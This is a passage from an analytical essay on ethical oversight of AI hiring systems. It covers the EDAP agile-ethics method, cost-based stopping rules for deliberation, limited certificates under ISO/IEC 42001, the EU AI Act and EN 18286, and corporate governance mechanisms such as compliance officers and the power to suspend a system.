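In the 2020 version, the team also looks for bias and for conflicts between values. Bias can come from existing institutions and attitudes, from technical limitations, or from how people use the system. The retailer's team would soon find a conflict. It needs to know which applicants are carers to check whether the ranking treats them fairly, but some carers would rather not say. The team might decide to ask a voluntary question and keep the answers from recruiters. It would then record the requirement, the mechanism,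 the options it rejected and its reasons.

In the 2020 version, a team needs an ethical system review only when ordinary weighing of a conflict has produced no reasonable recommendation. The team sets out arguments for and against under three headings: duty, consequences, and virtue or professional ethos. On the question about caring, someone might argue from duty that applicants are entitled to keep their family lives private. Someone else might reply that, without the answers, nobody could detect a penalty against carers. A third person might say that a conscientious engineer does not release a ranking she cannot test. The team records the arguments and its judgement. If it rejects the feature, it starts again from the value analysis.

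In the last activity, verification, Zuber and colleagues have the team ask what good test cases would be and how much work the checking would take. The retailer's team could write 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in a five-year gap. If the CV with the gap ranked lower in 14 of the pairs, the mechanism would have failed, perhaps because the program had inferred the gap from the dates of earlier jobs. The team adds the results to the record. It should also note any value it could not build in and why, since the 2020 questions cover both.

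These activities fit around Scrum fairly easily. As Pretschner and colleagues describe it, the product owner and the client identify the main values and put them in the product backlog, and the developers work out mechanisms for those values in each sprint.

An outsider could learn a lot from such a record, but a record can be complete whichever decision it documents. Zuber and colleagues illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, with a call centre that records conversations to train its staff. The client wants software that detects aggressive calls by analysing the emotion in people's voices. The works council wants to protect the staff's privacy, and the company has had a case of illegal data use. The best programs are 77.1% accurate, compared with 85.7% for people.

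Zuber and colleagues then give two conclusions a team might reach. It might decide that the client's welfare matters more than a possible but unlikely misuse, or that it does not want its name on a product that people use to violate human dignity. The first team would presumably build the feature and the second would refuse, yet both would have followed EDAP. Zuber and colleagues leave the decision to the team and ask that its reasons be clear enough for others to follow. They also let the team decide whether to build the system at all, a decision that Gogoll and colleagues reserve for people higher up.

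It is also uncertain how much of this work developers can do alone. Some researchers have proposed placing an ethicist in every development team. The EDAP group considers this too expensive for smaller companies and doubts that there are enough suitable ethicists, but thinks developers can manage up to a point with proper guidance. Pretschner and colleagues in the group tried out programming courses with ethics at the Technical University of Munich and judged that they went well, but every student began by arguing only from consequences, and the students needed close supervision from ethicists. Experienced developers may need less help than students, but a company without ethicists may not get the same results.

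One problem with leaving the hard questions to specialists is that ethical decisions can fall to developers even if no one planned it. Gogoll and colleagues mention Google's handling of requests to remove personal information from its search results. In some cases, a software engineer flagged a request as a bug and in effect made the final decision, without a last review by the legal team.

### Other methods for building ethics in

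*Ethics by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, by Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow (2023), gives developers a set of values to start from, whereas EDAP has each team identify its own. Brey and Dainow turn the values into requirements, and the requirements into tasks for each phase of development. A team using their method would find it harder to overlook a listed value such as privacy, but might more easily overlook something that is not on the list. Brey and Dainow say that their method cannot guarantee an ethical system.

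IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, takes a similar approach. It sets out five processes for identifying ethical values and carrying them into a system's design, and suggests an initial catalogue of values. The EDAP group objects that the standard assumes people can identify ethical issues before anyone writes the software. The group points out that agile methods became popular because this kind of long-range planning so often failed.

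The retailer's case partly supports both sides. The team can know before writing any code that the ranking must not disadvantage women, but it can hardly know that the program will infer career breaks from job dates until there is a program to test. A sensible team would look for values at the start, as IEEE recommends, and expect to find more later.

*Value based Engineering for Ethics by Design* presents a method that draws on the work behind the IEEE standard. It discusses the difficulty of measuring how ethical a system is, which anyone certifying the product would have to overcome. It also discusses the challenge of responsibility in networks of connected services that no single company controls. The retailer would face the second problem if its system sent CVs to another company's language model, because its team could deliberate carefully and still not know when that model had changed.

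The EDAP project ended with a simpler framework than it began with. bidt's *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)* describes how a team identifies what is ethically relevant, weighs the values and conflicts, and then embeds a suitable solution in the software and the way it works. bidt adds that, besides good will, individual developers need time, clear responsibilities and room to talk, which only the company can provide.

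### When is deliberation good enough?

These methods help a team deliberate, but the team still has to know when it has done enough. For this, the EDAP group uses satisficing, an idea the economist Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. In a 1956 paper, Simon imagined a simple creature looking for food. It needs only enough to live on, not the best food in its territory, so it can stop looking once it has found enough. Simon called such a standard an aspiration level. The level can change, as when someone selling a house lowers her asking price because no offer has reached it.

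In 2010 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer applied satisficing to morality. He argued that much moral behaviour comes from simple rules, such as doing what one's peers do or accepting the default, so its results depend heavily on people's environment. For example, countries that treat everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out tend to have many more potential donors than countries where people must opt in. Changing the environment may therefore do more good than trying to improve people's character. The EDAP group regards the sprint as such an environment because its deadlines help developers reach decisions on time.

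The EDAP group applies the aspiration level to the deliberation itself, so a team may stop once it has given a value "good enough" consideration. Simon's creature can tell when it has eaten enough, but a team has only its own judgement to go by, and it could be satisfied without ever having thought about carers.

The retailer could instead set an aspiration level for the product, such as the three-point limit on the gap in selection rates. Outsiders could then check whether the team was entitled to stop, but only as judged by that limit.

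### The cost of another cycle

A cost-benefit version of the stopping rule looks more exact. Let p be the chance that another review cycle would change the team's decision for the better, L the loss that the change would avoid, and c the cost of the cycle. The team runs another cycle as long as

p × L > c.

If L is €1,000,000 and c is €20,000, the team should stop once p falls below 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%.

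Much of this is sensible. The team deliberates longer when the stakes are higher, as the EDAP group recommends, and doesn't spend weeks on minor decisions such as the colour of a button. But under this rule, a team can be right to stop and still be wrong about the system. If p is 1%, another cycle would cost €20,000 for an expected benefit of €10,000, so the team stops, even though there is a 1% chance that the skipped cycle would have prevented a loss of €1,000,000.

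But looking only one cycle ahead can mislead a team. Suppose the retailer's developers need one cycle to write test CVs and a second to run the tests. The first cycle would change no decision on its own, so p is zero and they would never begin. Yet the two cycles together cost €40,000, and if they have a 5% chance of exposing a fault, and exposing it is worth €1,000,000, their expected benefit is €50,000. The team should therefore compare whole review plans, although this makes the calculation harder.

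A more serious difficulty is where the numbers come from. Suppose p is 5%. If the retailer counts only what it might lose through lawsuits and bad publicity, it might put L at €200,000. The expected benefit of another cycle is then €10,000, and the team stops. If the retailer also counts the wages that wrongly rejected applicants would lose, L might be €1,000,000. The expected benefit is then €50,000, and the team continues. The decision therefore depends on whose losses the retailer counts, which is an ethical question. It is also an ethical question what price to put on an unfair rejection that costs an applicant no money because she soon finds another job.

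The team also has to estimate p, the chance of finding something new, which depends partly on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. A team whose members have never taken a career break might put it at 1%, while a more varied team might put it at 10%. Finding nothing in the last cycle should lower the estimate, but how much depends on whether the team looked in the right places.

The developers could study these numbers more carefully before deciding. But the study would take resources too, so they would first have to decide whether it was worthwhile, which would require further estimates. Economists have long known about this regress. John Conlisk discussed it in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). If thinking takes effort, a person might try to work out the best amount of thinking to do, but working this out also takes effort, and may be harder than the original problem. Barton Lipman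 showed in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991) that a formal model can represent the whole regress. Deciding how to decide is therefore at least a coherent idea, though this does not give the retailer's team a value for p.

In practice the regress is often harmless. If every honest estimate of p lies between 10% and 30%, the team should run another cycle and doesn't need to refine the figure. If the estimates lie between 1.5% and 2.5%, the team may make the wrong choice, but the expected cost of the mistake is at most €5,000.

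The rule gives no useful answer when estimates of p are far apart. If reasonable people put p anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the next cycle is worth somewhere between €1,000 and €200,000. Such disagreement is likely with a new kind of AI system used on people the developers know little about. Even then, the rule is useful because it makes the team state its assumptions, so that someone else can dispute them.

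### What a deadline settles

A deadline avoids the regress because a team can tell that four hours have passed without estimating anything. The EDAP group treats deadlines and satisficing as complementary, but satisficing means stopping once a standard is met, and a team can run out of time before meeting the standard or meet it with time left. Companies choose sprint lengths to suit their planning, and there is no reason to expect those lengths to match the difficulty of an ethical question.

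The group answers that a team can carry an unfinished question into the next sprint. This is good advice, but it removes much of the deadline's appeal, because a team that may always postpone a question could keep doing so until the release date. If the team may not postpone, it will have an answer on time, though perhaps not a good one.

Pretschner and colleagues have a fair reply for true dilemmas, which more discussion would not resolve anyway. But many disagreements are not true dilemmas. If two developers disagree about whether the ranking penalises carers, they can test it, and a vote at the end of the meeting would be a poor substitute. Before a team settles a disagreement just to meet a deadline, it should ask whether anyone could find out something that would change people's minds.

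One of the group's examples is a doll that uses ChatGPT to talk with children. If time runs out during planning before the developers agree about one of the doll's features, they leave it out of the sprint. They hand it back to the product owner and, if necessary, to an ethics specialist, and work on something else.

This rule is cautious for a new feature, because a feature that hasn't been built can't harm a child. But the retailer's team may be arguing about a correction to an existing system. If the team cannot agree on whether to remove the penalty for career breaks, and the item goes back to the product owner, the system keeps rejecting carers in the meantime. For a correction, switching off the disputed part of the scoring until the team decides would be safer.

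Pretschner states in slides that "ethical consideration doesn't stop at a specific moment in time", and that the context of an AI system changes continuously. This consideration must therefore continue after a sprint ends, and the group is best understood as offering reasonable points at which to pause it. That is enough for a team that wants to release software responsibly, but it does not guarantee that the software is ethical.

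### A certificate of deliberation

Pretschner lists four things that could be certified: the product, the individual, the process and the organisation. He does not choose among them in the slides, but EDAP best suits a process certificate. Its activities leave a record, and Zuber and colleagues wanted that record to let third parties follow and check a team's decisions. An assessor could confirm that the retailer's team had listed the people its system affects, identified conflicts between values, given reasons for its choices and tested the results. She could also compare the dates of the discussions with the dates of changes to the software, to check that the team had not written up its reasons afterwards.

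She could certify that the team deliberated and recorded its deliberation. For the retailer, the certificate might read: "Before releasing version 2.1, the team deliberated on 14 ethical issues under EDAP. It decided 12 and carried two forward." This is more informative than a statement that the team followed an ethics procedure, because a reader can ask which issues the team considered and which it left open. It would not establish that the 12 decisions were right, since both call-centre teams could earn the same certificate even though one would have built the feature and the other would have refused.

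An assessor could also judge how good a team's reasons are. She might refuse a certificate to a team that had never asked whom its system might harm, or that had dismissed an objection without an argument. But she would be making an ethical judgement of her own, and she should say so on the certificate.

The record may be more useful to the rejected applicant than the certificate. If the retailer lets her see it, she can look up the decision about career breaks and find that the team made an exception for jobs that need recent experience. She can then argue that the job she applied for doesn't need recent experience, or that the team should not have made the exception.

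## The case for certifying limited claims

A retailer choosing among six hiring systems is unlikely to read six records of deliberation. It wants something short that it can compare across suppliers, such as a certificate. Many people who favour certification accept that no short statement can establish that a system is ethical, so they would certify narrower claims. A limited certificate might read: "Version 2.1, used to rank applicants for sales jobs, met the five criteria listed below when an outside laboratory tested it in March 2027. This certificate expires in March 2028, or sooner if the supplier retrains the system."

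These limits address many of the objections to a full certificate. The list of criteria settles which facts count, so the laboratory can finish its work. It doesn't have to judge software that nobody has written or jobs that nobody has described to it. The expiry date allows for consequences that appear only after release. The laboratory may still make a mistake, but another laboratory could repeat the tests and find it.

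### What a certificate is worth to a buyer

The economic case for such certificates is that makers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. This makes it hard for a buyer to pick a good supplier before a sale and to find out afterwards whether that supplier is keeping its promises. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) draws on management research to argue that certificates can narrow this gap in knowledge.

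Some of what a buyer wants to know can only be seen across many cases. Economists call this a credence attribute, and fairness is an example. A rejected applicant sees one decision, so she can't tell whether the system ranks women over fifty lower than other people, but an assessor with 10,000 applications can. Other facts can't be seen from outside in any number of cases, such as whether the team tested its program on CVs with career gaps before release. Cihon and colleagues call these Potemkin attributes, and an assessor needs access to the supplier's records to check them.

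A small calculation shows how a certificate could rescue the "market for lemons". Suppose half the suppliers of hiring systems are careful and half are careless. A careful system costs €80,000 to build and is worth €100,000 to the retailer, while a careless one is worth €40,000. If the retailer can't tell them apart, it will pay no more than the average, €70,000, and careful suppliers will go out of business. Now suppose an assessor passes 95% of careful systems and 10% of careless ones. The chance that a certified system is careful is

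0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 90%.

A certified system is then worth about €94,000 to the retailer, which is enough to keep careful suppliers in the market.

Certifying limited claims only works if buyers ask for certificates. In 2020, Malta launched a voluntary scheme that was limited in the way supporters of this approach recommend. Each certificate was to cover one AI system for one use, and in most cases the scheme required software to limit the effects of specified failures, as well as a log stored within Maltese jurisdiction. When Cihon and colleagues reviewed the scheme the following year, nobody had applied.

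The argument also concerns the buyer, which is the retailer, not the rejected applicant. The retailer wants good staff and no lawsuits. A certificate that reassures it about both may leave out things that matter a great deal to the applicant, such as whether anyone can explain the decision to her. A law or a public body could add her concerns to the criteria, but the market will do so only as far as retailers care about them.

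### Empty certificates and bad criteria

Cihon and colleagues support certification, but much of their paper is about how it fails. One failure is symbolic adoption, in which a company earns the certificate without changing its practices. For example, the retailer's supplier might write a policy on career breaks that its developers never read. If the assessor in the calculation above passed 80% of careless systems instead of 10%, a certified system would be worth only about €73,000, and careful suppliers would lose money again.

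The remedies drawn from earlier research are sensible. Assessors should be independent and qualified, gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and keep checking after the certificate is issued. A company that fails should lose reputation or customers. But the assessment should also be light enough not to deter good companies, which is hard to combine with continuous independent testing. Some of the cited studies found that companies with higher revenues adopt certification more substantively because they can afford to. If the retailer uses certificates to identify careful suppliers, it may therefore be selecting partly for wealth.

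A company can also meet all the criteria without advancing their purpose. A rule that requires a particular dataset because it represents many groups well will hold suppliers back once a better dataset appears. Solving one problem can make another worse, which Cihon and colleagues compare to lying on a waterbed. A supplier might bring its selection rates for men and women within three percentage points of each other by shortlisting more young women, while women over fifty do no better.

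They propose relying less on rigid rules and more on changing a company's culture, so that staff do the right thing in circumstances nobody foresaw. That may well be better for applicants, but it is harder to certify. An assessor can measure selection rates in an afternoon but can hardly measure whether a team is committed to fairness, so the criteria that are easiest to certify may do the least to change conduct.

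Their ratings of certification schemes reflect this difficulty. They judged seven programmes and proposals, partly on whether the certificate would be accurate and partly on whether the criteria would serve their purpose. Outside certification of organisations scored high for accuracy, and self-certification scored low. They rated outside certification of AI systems medium in the text but high in the summary table. No type of scheme scored above medium for how well its criteria would serve their purpose. These ratings are judgements, mostly about new or unbuilt schemes, and the group doesn't present them as measurements.

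### What the main schemes examine

In 2021 Cihon and colleagues found no AI scheme that certified how a company manages its processes. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, now fills that gap. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation states which it uses and justifies leaving out the rest.

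Independent bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates, usually on a three-year cycle with a shorter check each year. A certificate states that the organisation's management system, within a named scope, conforms to the standard. A supplier could therefore seek certification for the office that builds its chatbots and leave out the one that builds its hiring system. If the certificate does cover the hiring team, the applicant learns that somebody had to consider the effect on people like her, but not what they concluded or how the system ranked her.

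IEEE CertifAIEd is closer to a product certificate than IEEE 7000, which guides designers. CertifAIEd assessors examine a finished system and the evidence behind it. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and a system that passes may carry a mark. Cihon and colleagues reviewed the programme while IEEE was still developing it and had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications. They recommended separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias, so that buyers would not take a pass in one area as a pass in another. IEEE also offers a CertifAIEd credential for individual professionals, so a retailer that sees the name in a sales brochure should check whether the software or an employee is certified.

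Luciano Floridi and colleagues at Oxford designed capAI (2022) for makers assessing their own systems under the draft of the EU's AI Act. The maker works through an internal review protocol that follows a system from design to retirement, and normally keeps the answers confidential. It also fills in a datasheet for the EU's public database and may give customers a scorecard, based on its own review, that summarises the system's purpose, values, data and governance. No outside body has to take part, and capAI doesn't end in a certificate in ISO/IEC's sense.

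These schemes leave much of the choice of ethical criteria to others. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, try to supply such criteria. Their University of Bonn catalogue sets minimum requirements for fairness, privacy, safety, sustainability, transparency and truthfulness. For each, it gives tools for developers and examples of systems at each of the AI Act's risk levels. Its only requirement for systems at the "unacceptable" level is to terminate them. The catalogue is a blueprint that a certifier could adopt, so it names no assessor and comes with no certificate.

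Corrêa and Mönig acknowledge that "easy yes-or-no answers do not exist regarding ethics", that most dilemmas depend heavily on context and that the context changes. This is nearly the argument against certificates, but they conclude from it that minimum requirements should vary with the field of use, the level of risk and the people affected.

Some of their general requirements would still be hard to certify. One is that developers must involve all potentially affected stakeholders, including members of vulnerable groups. The retailer's system affects everyone who might apply for a job there, so no team could show that it had involved them all. A certifier would have to replace this with a narrower requirement, which can be checked because someone has decided whom to leave out. An example would be to require meetings with carers, older applicants and people who write in a second language.

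### A trial on a real system

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* describes a team's attempt to certify existing software with Fraunhofer's catalogue. The software was the interactive film's original emotion recognition system, which the team later rebuilt. Its developers had moved on to other work. The trained model used in the installation was not public, so the team assumed it was a standard network from a free software package called EmoPy, and that it recognised anger, fear, calm and surprise.

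The team rated the risk as medium in four of the catalogue's six dimensions and examined two of those, reliability and fairness. They found that the system worked well enough within its scope but lacked complete documentation and tests of robustness. They also found that nobody had defined which groups the system should treat alike or how to measure whether it did. They concluded that the system could not be certified without significant further work.

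This is some of the best evidence for limited claims, because the criteria produced a refusal with reasons a developer could act on. A developer can take "Define the groups and choose a measure" as a task for the next sprint, but could not have done the same with a general verdict that the system was unethical.

The trial also exposed a weakness in the method. The catalogue relies almost entirely on documents and contains no direct instruction to examine the code. In 2025, the team judged from documents that the system performed well enough. The same researchers found how low the model's confidence in its own predictions was only when they tested it for their later paper. Following Cihon and colleagues' advice that assessors gather their own evidence would have made a difference.

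The catalogue gives little guidance on how to answer its questions, so two assessors might apply different standards. The team found it thorough but slow, and some questions nearly duplicated others. The team tried it on only one old system, without the developers there to fill in missing information, so it is hard to say how slow it would be for an ordinary company.

### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

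The AI Act requires limited claims of this kind for high-risk systems. After the maker of a hiring system completes the internal control procedure, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles.

The Act treats biometric systems, including those that infer emotions from faces, more strictly. Under its 2024 text, their makers may use internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the task. A commercial version of the film's emotion recognition system would probably fall into this group. If AI is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift, the maker follows the existing procedure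 for that product and adds the AI requirements to it.

A notified body examines the maker's quality management system and its technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the maker's are inadequate. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and returns periodically to audit the quality management system. The body's identification number appears beside the CE marking. A hiring system assessed under internal control has no such number, so a buyer can tell that no notified body examined it.

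The quality management system matters on every route. Article 17 of the Act requires the maker to have written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents, and to state who is responsible for what. Makers can now follow a standard for this, EN 18286, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it.

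The word "quality" could mislead a buyer. A draft of the standard, ELOT's *prEN 18286*, explains that quality here can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. A supplier could therefore run an excellent quality management system and still sell a hiring tool that is bad at finding good shop assistants. Following EN 18286 also does not create a presumption that the tool meets the Act's other requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the subjects whose standards are still in development.

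The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus of 8 July 2026, gives the delay as one reason for changing the AI Act. The December 2027 date for hiring systems also applies to the Act's other listed uses, including biometrics, while the rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has issued no substitute, makers of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body.

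The choice of criteria is disputed. Following a harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance, which the Commission calls automatic in a reply published by the European Ombudsman. The people who write the standard therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Consumers had some voice in EN 18286 through ANEC, which represents them in European standard-setting, but rejected job applicants have no obvious equivalent.

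### Expiry and reassessment

A certificate for a changing system has to expire, and the simplest limit is a fixed date. Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies can issue certificates for up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for the uses the Act lists. They can renew a certificate after reassessing the system. An expiry date is easy to check, but the system may change before then.

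The Act therefore also requires reassessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change after release that the supplier did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If the retailer began using its system to decide which employees to promote, that would change its purpose. Retraining on this year's applications is harder to classify, because the supplier has to judge whether it affects compliance. Under internal control, nobody else checks that judgement beforehand, and the supplier saves the money a reassessment would cost if it decides that retraining doesn't affect compliance.

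Small changes can also add up. In the earlier example, the gap between men's and women's selection rates was 1.7 percentage points, and the limit was three. Suppose the supplier updates the system every month and each update widens the gap by a tenth of a point. After fourteen updates the gap would be over the limit, though no single update would have looked substantial. A four-year certificate issued at the start would still have almost three years to run.

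A better expiry rule for this claim would end the certificate as soon as the gap in selection rates reached three points, which the supplier could check every month. This comes close to the continuous assessment that Cihon and colleagues recommend. It suits numerical claims, but not a claim that the team consulted the right people, which nobody can recalculate each month.

The criteria also go out of date. A supplier might renew its certificate on time for ten years against criteria that nobody has revised, even though researchers have since found better ways to measure bias. Cihon and colleagues suggest that an expert body review the criteria regularly, and that a scheme end automatically unless someone updates them. They expect technical criteria to date fastest, and would give more weight to things that keep their value, such as ethics training for developers. But that training is only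 distantly related to how the system ranks the applicant, so a scheme that followed this advice would stay current longer partly because she could learn less from its certificate.

### Whether buyers notice the limits

Even if the criteria are current, a system can meet them all and still treat people wrongly. Suppose a certificate's privacy criterion is that the system collects nothing about applicants' family lives, and its fairness criterion is that the system shortlists men and women at similar rates. The retailer's system could meet both and still penalise carers. Meeting the privacy criterion would make the penalty harder to find, because nobody would know which applicants were carers. The certifier could add a criterion about carers, but it might conflict with the privacy criterion. Corrêa and Mönig acknowledge such trade-offs among their own requirements and set no fixed order of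 priority.

Defenders of limited certificates answer that the certifier never claimed the system was right overall. They are correct about the wording. A roadworthiness certificate isn't false just because the car's owner drives badly. A limited claim can also be worth having for its own sake. For example, a retailer worried about sex discrimination has good reason to want to know its selection rates.

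However, the answer is hard to reconcile with the economic argument. In the calculation above, the retailer paid more for a certified system because its supplier was probably careful, even about matters that nobody had tested. A certifier can't consistently tell buyers that the mark is a sign of general care and tell critics that it covers only five criteria. The inference to general care is reasonable as long as careful suppliers find the test much easier to pass than careless ones do. It weakens once certificates affect sales, because careless suppliers then have a reason to work only on the listed criteria.

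Organisations that promote standards sometimes encourage people to read more into them than they cover. EN 18286 covers how a supplier manages its work. Yet CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it to consumers as "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". *BS EN 18286:2026*, from the British standards body BSI, recommends it as a way to strengthen customers' confidence in a company's AI systems. Better management may well lead to fairer systems, but a buyer could easily think that someone had tested the product.

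There is better evidence about how people interpret drug approvals. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011) and found that 39% wrongly believed the US drug regulator approves only "extremely effective" drugs, while 25% wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. AI certificates are less familiar than drug approvals, so people may misunderstand them at least as often. However, a retailer's purchasing department should read them more carefully than the public does.

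Schwartz and Woloshin also tested a remedy. They asked people to choose between a drug proven to reduce heart attacks and one proven only to lower cholesterol. Without any explanation, 59% chose the first. When a short note explained that lower cholesterol doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks, 71% did, though more than a quarter still chose the other drug. The retailer's careers page could carry a similar note beside the certificate, stating that nobody had tested how the system ranks carers or applicants over fifty.

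## The case for relying on corporate governance

Applicants can learn from a note beside a certificate that nobody tested how the system ranks carers, but the note doesn't oblige anyone to test it. People who would rely on corporate governance want someone in the company to have that obligation. If a later fact can overturn any verdict on an AI system, a great deal depends on what the company does when such a fact appears. Somebody must have a duty to keep looking and the power to withdraw the system, and the company must be liable for the harm the system causes. On this view, ethical control should apply to the company more than to the system.

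### Why principles work better in medicine

Much of the reasoning comes from *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), which compares AI development with medicine. Published AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt doubts they will work as well because AI developers lack four things that doctors have.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A job applicant has no such relationship with the retailer that is hiring or the company that supplies its hiring software. The applicant wants a fair hearing, the retailer wants good staff quickly, and the supplier wants to sell software. The supplier's employees owe their duty mainly to its shareholders.

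Doctors also have norms that their profession has revised over centuries, often after scandals. American research ethics, for instance, changed after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields with different customs, and they may never find out whom their decisions harmed.

Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and precedents from earlier cases, but when Mittelstadt wrote, most trials of methods for building values into software had taken place at universities. Doctors are also accountable for negligence and can lose their licences or face malpractice suits, whereas a professional body that expels a programmer usually can't stop him from working.

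Mittelstadt acknowledges that none of this has entirely prevented medical negligence, and that hospitals face commercial pressure too. The comparison also doesn't settle what to do about AI. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. He also suggests moving from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations, because a focus on individual wrongdoers diverts attention from business models. If the supplier charges the retailer for every application that recruiters no longer have to read, it profits from early rejections, and a conscientious developer can do little about that incentive.

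Accountability has changed most since 2019. The EU's AI Act will impose duties on the makers and users of hiring systems, and New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a published yearly bias audit. Developers also have more methods to choose from, including EDAP and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Professional norms have changed less. *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021) examines a proposal by Quebec's government to bring computing under its licensing rules for engineers, but in most places anyone may still write a hiring system. None of these laws requires anyone to put an applicant's interests first, as a doctor must put a patient's. Corporate governance therefore has to protect applicants inside companies whose interests differ from theirs.

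### Who can stop the system

The board of directors has the widest power, since it can order managers to withdraw any product, but it relies on managers to report problems. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have held since the Caremark case of 1996 that directors have a duty of oversight. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore that system's warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety.

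If the retailer were a Delaware company, its directors would be wise to ask for regular reports on the hiring system. But their duty to oversee the company is easy to meet, since directors who receive reports and misjudge them are seldom liable. The duty also mainly concerns breaches of law, so it may not cover a ranking that is lawful but treats carers badly. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to rejected applicants.

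Below the board, a compliance function checks that staff follow the law and the company's own rules. Gesser, Yannett and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, argue in *Why Ethical AI Initiatives Need Help from Corporate Compliance* that compliance changes conduct more than ethics teams do. They find that ethical principles are often too vague to settle a case. For example, if an insurer charges smokers more, and women in its market smoke more than men, women will pay more on average. This is probably lawful, but it is unclear whether it is ethical. Executives also fear that if they adopt a principle, their competitors will ignore it.

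Gesser and colleagues take the law on money laundering as their model. An American statute addressed the problem in 1970, but most banks had no sophisticated way of detecting suspicious transactions until a 1986 law required them to maintain compliance procedures, which they then built quickly. This is decent evidence that a clear legal duty makes companies set up procedures, though not that the banks laundered less money. Gesser and colleagues would also limit AI compliance, at least at first, to principles backed by law, such as non-discrimination and privacy, and pursue others, such as human dignity, by different means. A compliance officer who followed this advice might have no rule about carers unless the retailer had written one.

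Internal auditors check whether the other arrangements work. In the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020, the people who build and run a system manage its risks, and specialists such as compliance officers advise and challenge them. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. An internal auditor usually has full access but no power to stop anything herself. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, value her access to data and her chance to examine a system before release. They also point out that she has a conflict of interest, because her employer profits from the system she examines.

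Morley and colleagues propose an independent ethics board as a compromise. Its members are not employees, but they see the company's documents, data and code, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary. The members agree an ethical code with the people the company's systems affect, regularly audit the whole company's behaviour, and set out how to close down a system that breaches the code and repair the damage. The developers decide what the code means for each system and publish their reasons. Morley and colleagues admit that nobody yet knew whether this would work, and Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology start-ups, was testing only part of it.

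They want audits to continue after release because AI systems change as they learn, and some of their effects appear only in use. They also think an algorithm can be fairer than another, or than its earlier version, but not fair in absolute terms. They compare fairness to speed, since an object can be faster than another but not simply fast. If they are right, a certificate that a ranking is fair makes little sense. But a company must still decide how much unfairness is enough to switch a system off, just as a road needs a speed limit.

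Any of these people may miss what a junior developer knows. A whistleblower channel lets her report it without going through her manager. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have such a channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Her report can't stop the system by itself, but it can make it harder for the people who could stop it to say they didn't know.

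Some companies also change their legal form. Directors of a public benefit corporation in Delaware must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. The AI developer Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's business adopted it in 2025. The balancing duty helps directors defend themselves to shareholders if they withdraw a profitable system for the sake of the applicants it affects. The applicants themselves get much less protection, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty.

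### One complaint after release

Suppose a woman who spent five years caring for her father applies to the retailer for a sales job that needs no recent experience. The system ranks her low, and she writes to complain. The retailer requires every complaint about unfair ranking to go to its compliance officer within two working days. At many other companies, a recruiter would confirm that her score was low and close the case.

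The officer can't learn much from one application, so she asks for the figures since January. The system has ranked 8,000 applications, and recruiters read the top fifth. That fifth includes only 30 of the 400 applicants who had long career gaps and wanted jobs that need no recent experience. If gaps made no difference, it would include about 80, and chance would seldom change that number by more than 16. The 400 might be weaker candidates in other ways, so she also runs 200 pairs of test CVs that differ only in a five-year gap. The CV with the gap ranks lower in 150 pairs.

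On 12 March the compliance officer suspends the ranking. The operations director objects because the spring hiring season has just begun. But company policy lets her suspend a system for 14 days without anyone's consent, and only the board's risk committee can end the suspension early, after giving written reasons. Recruiters go back to reading the applications themselves.

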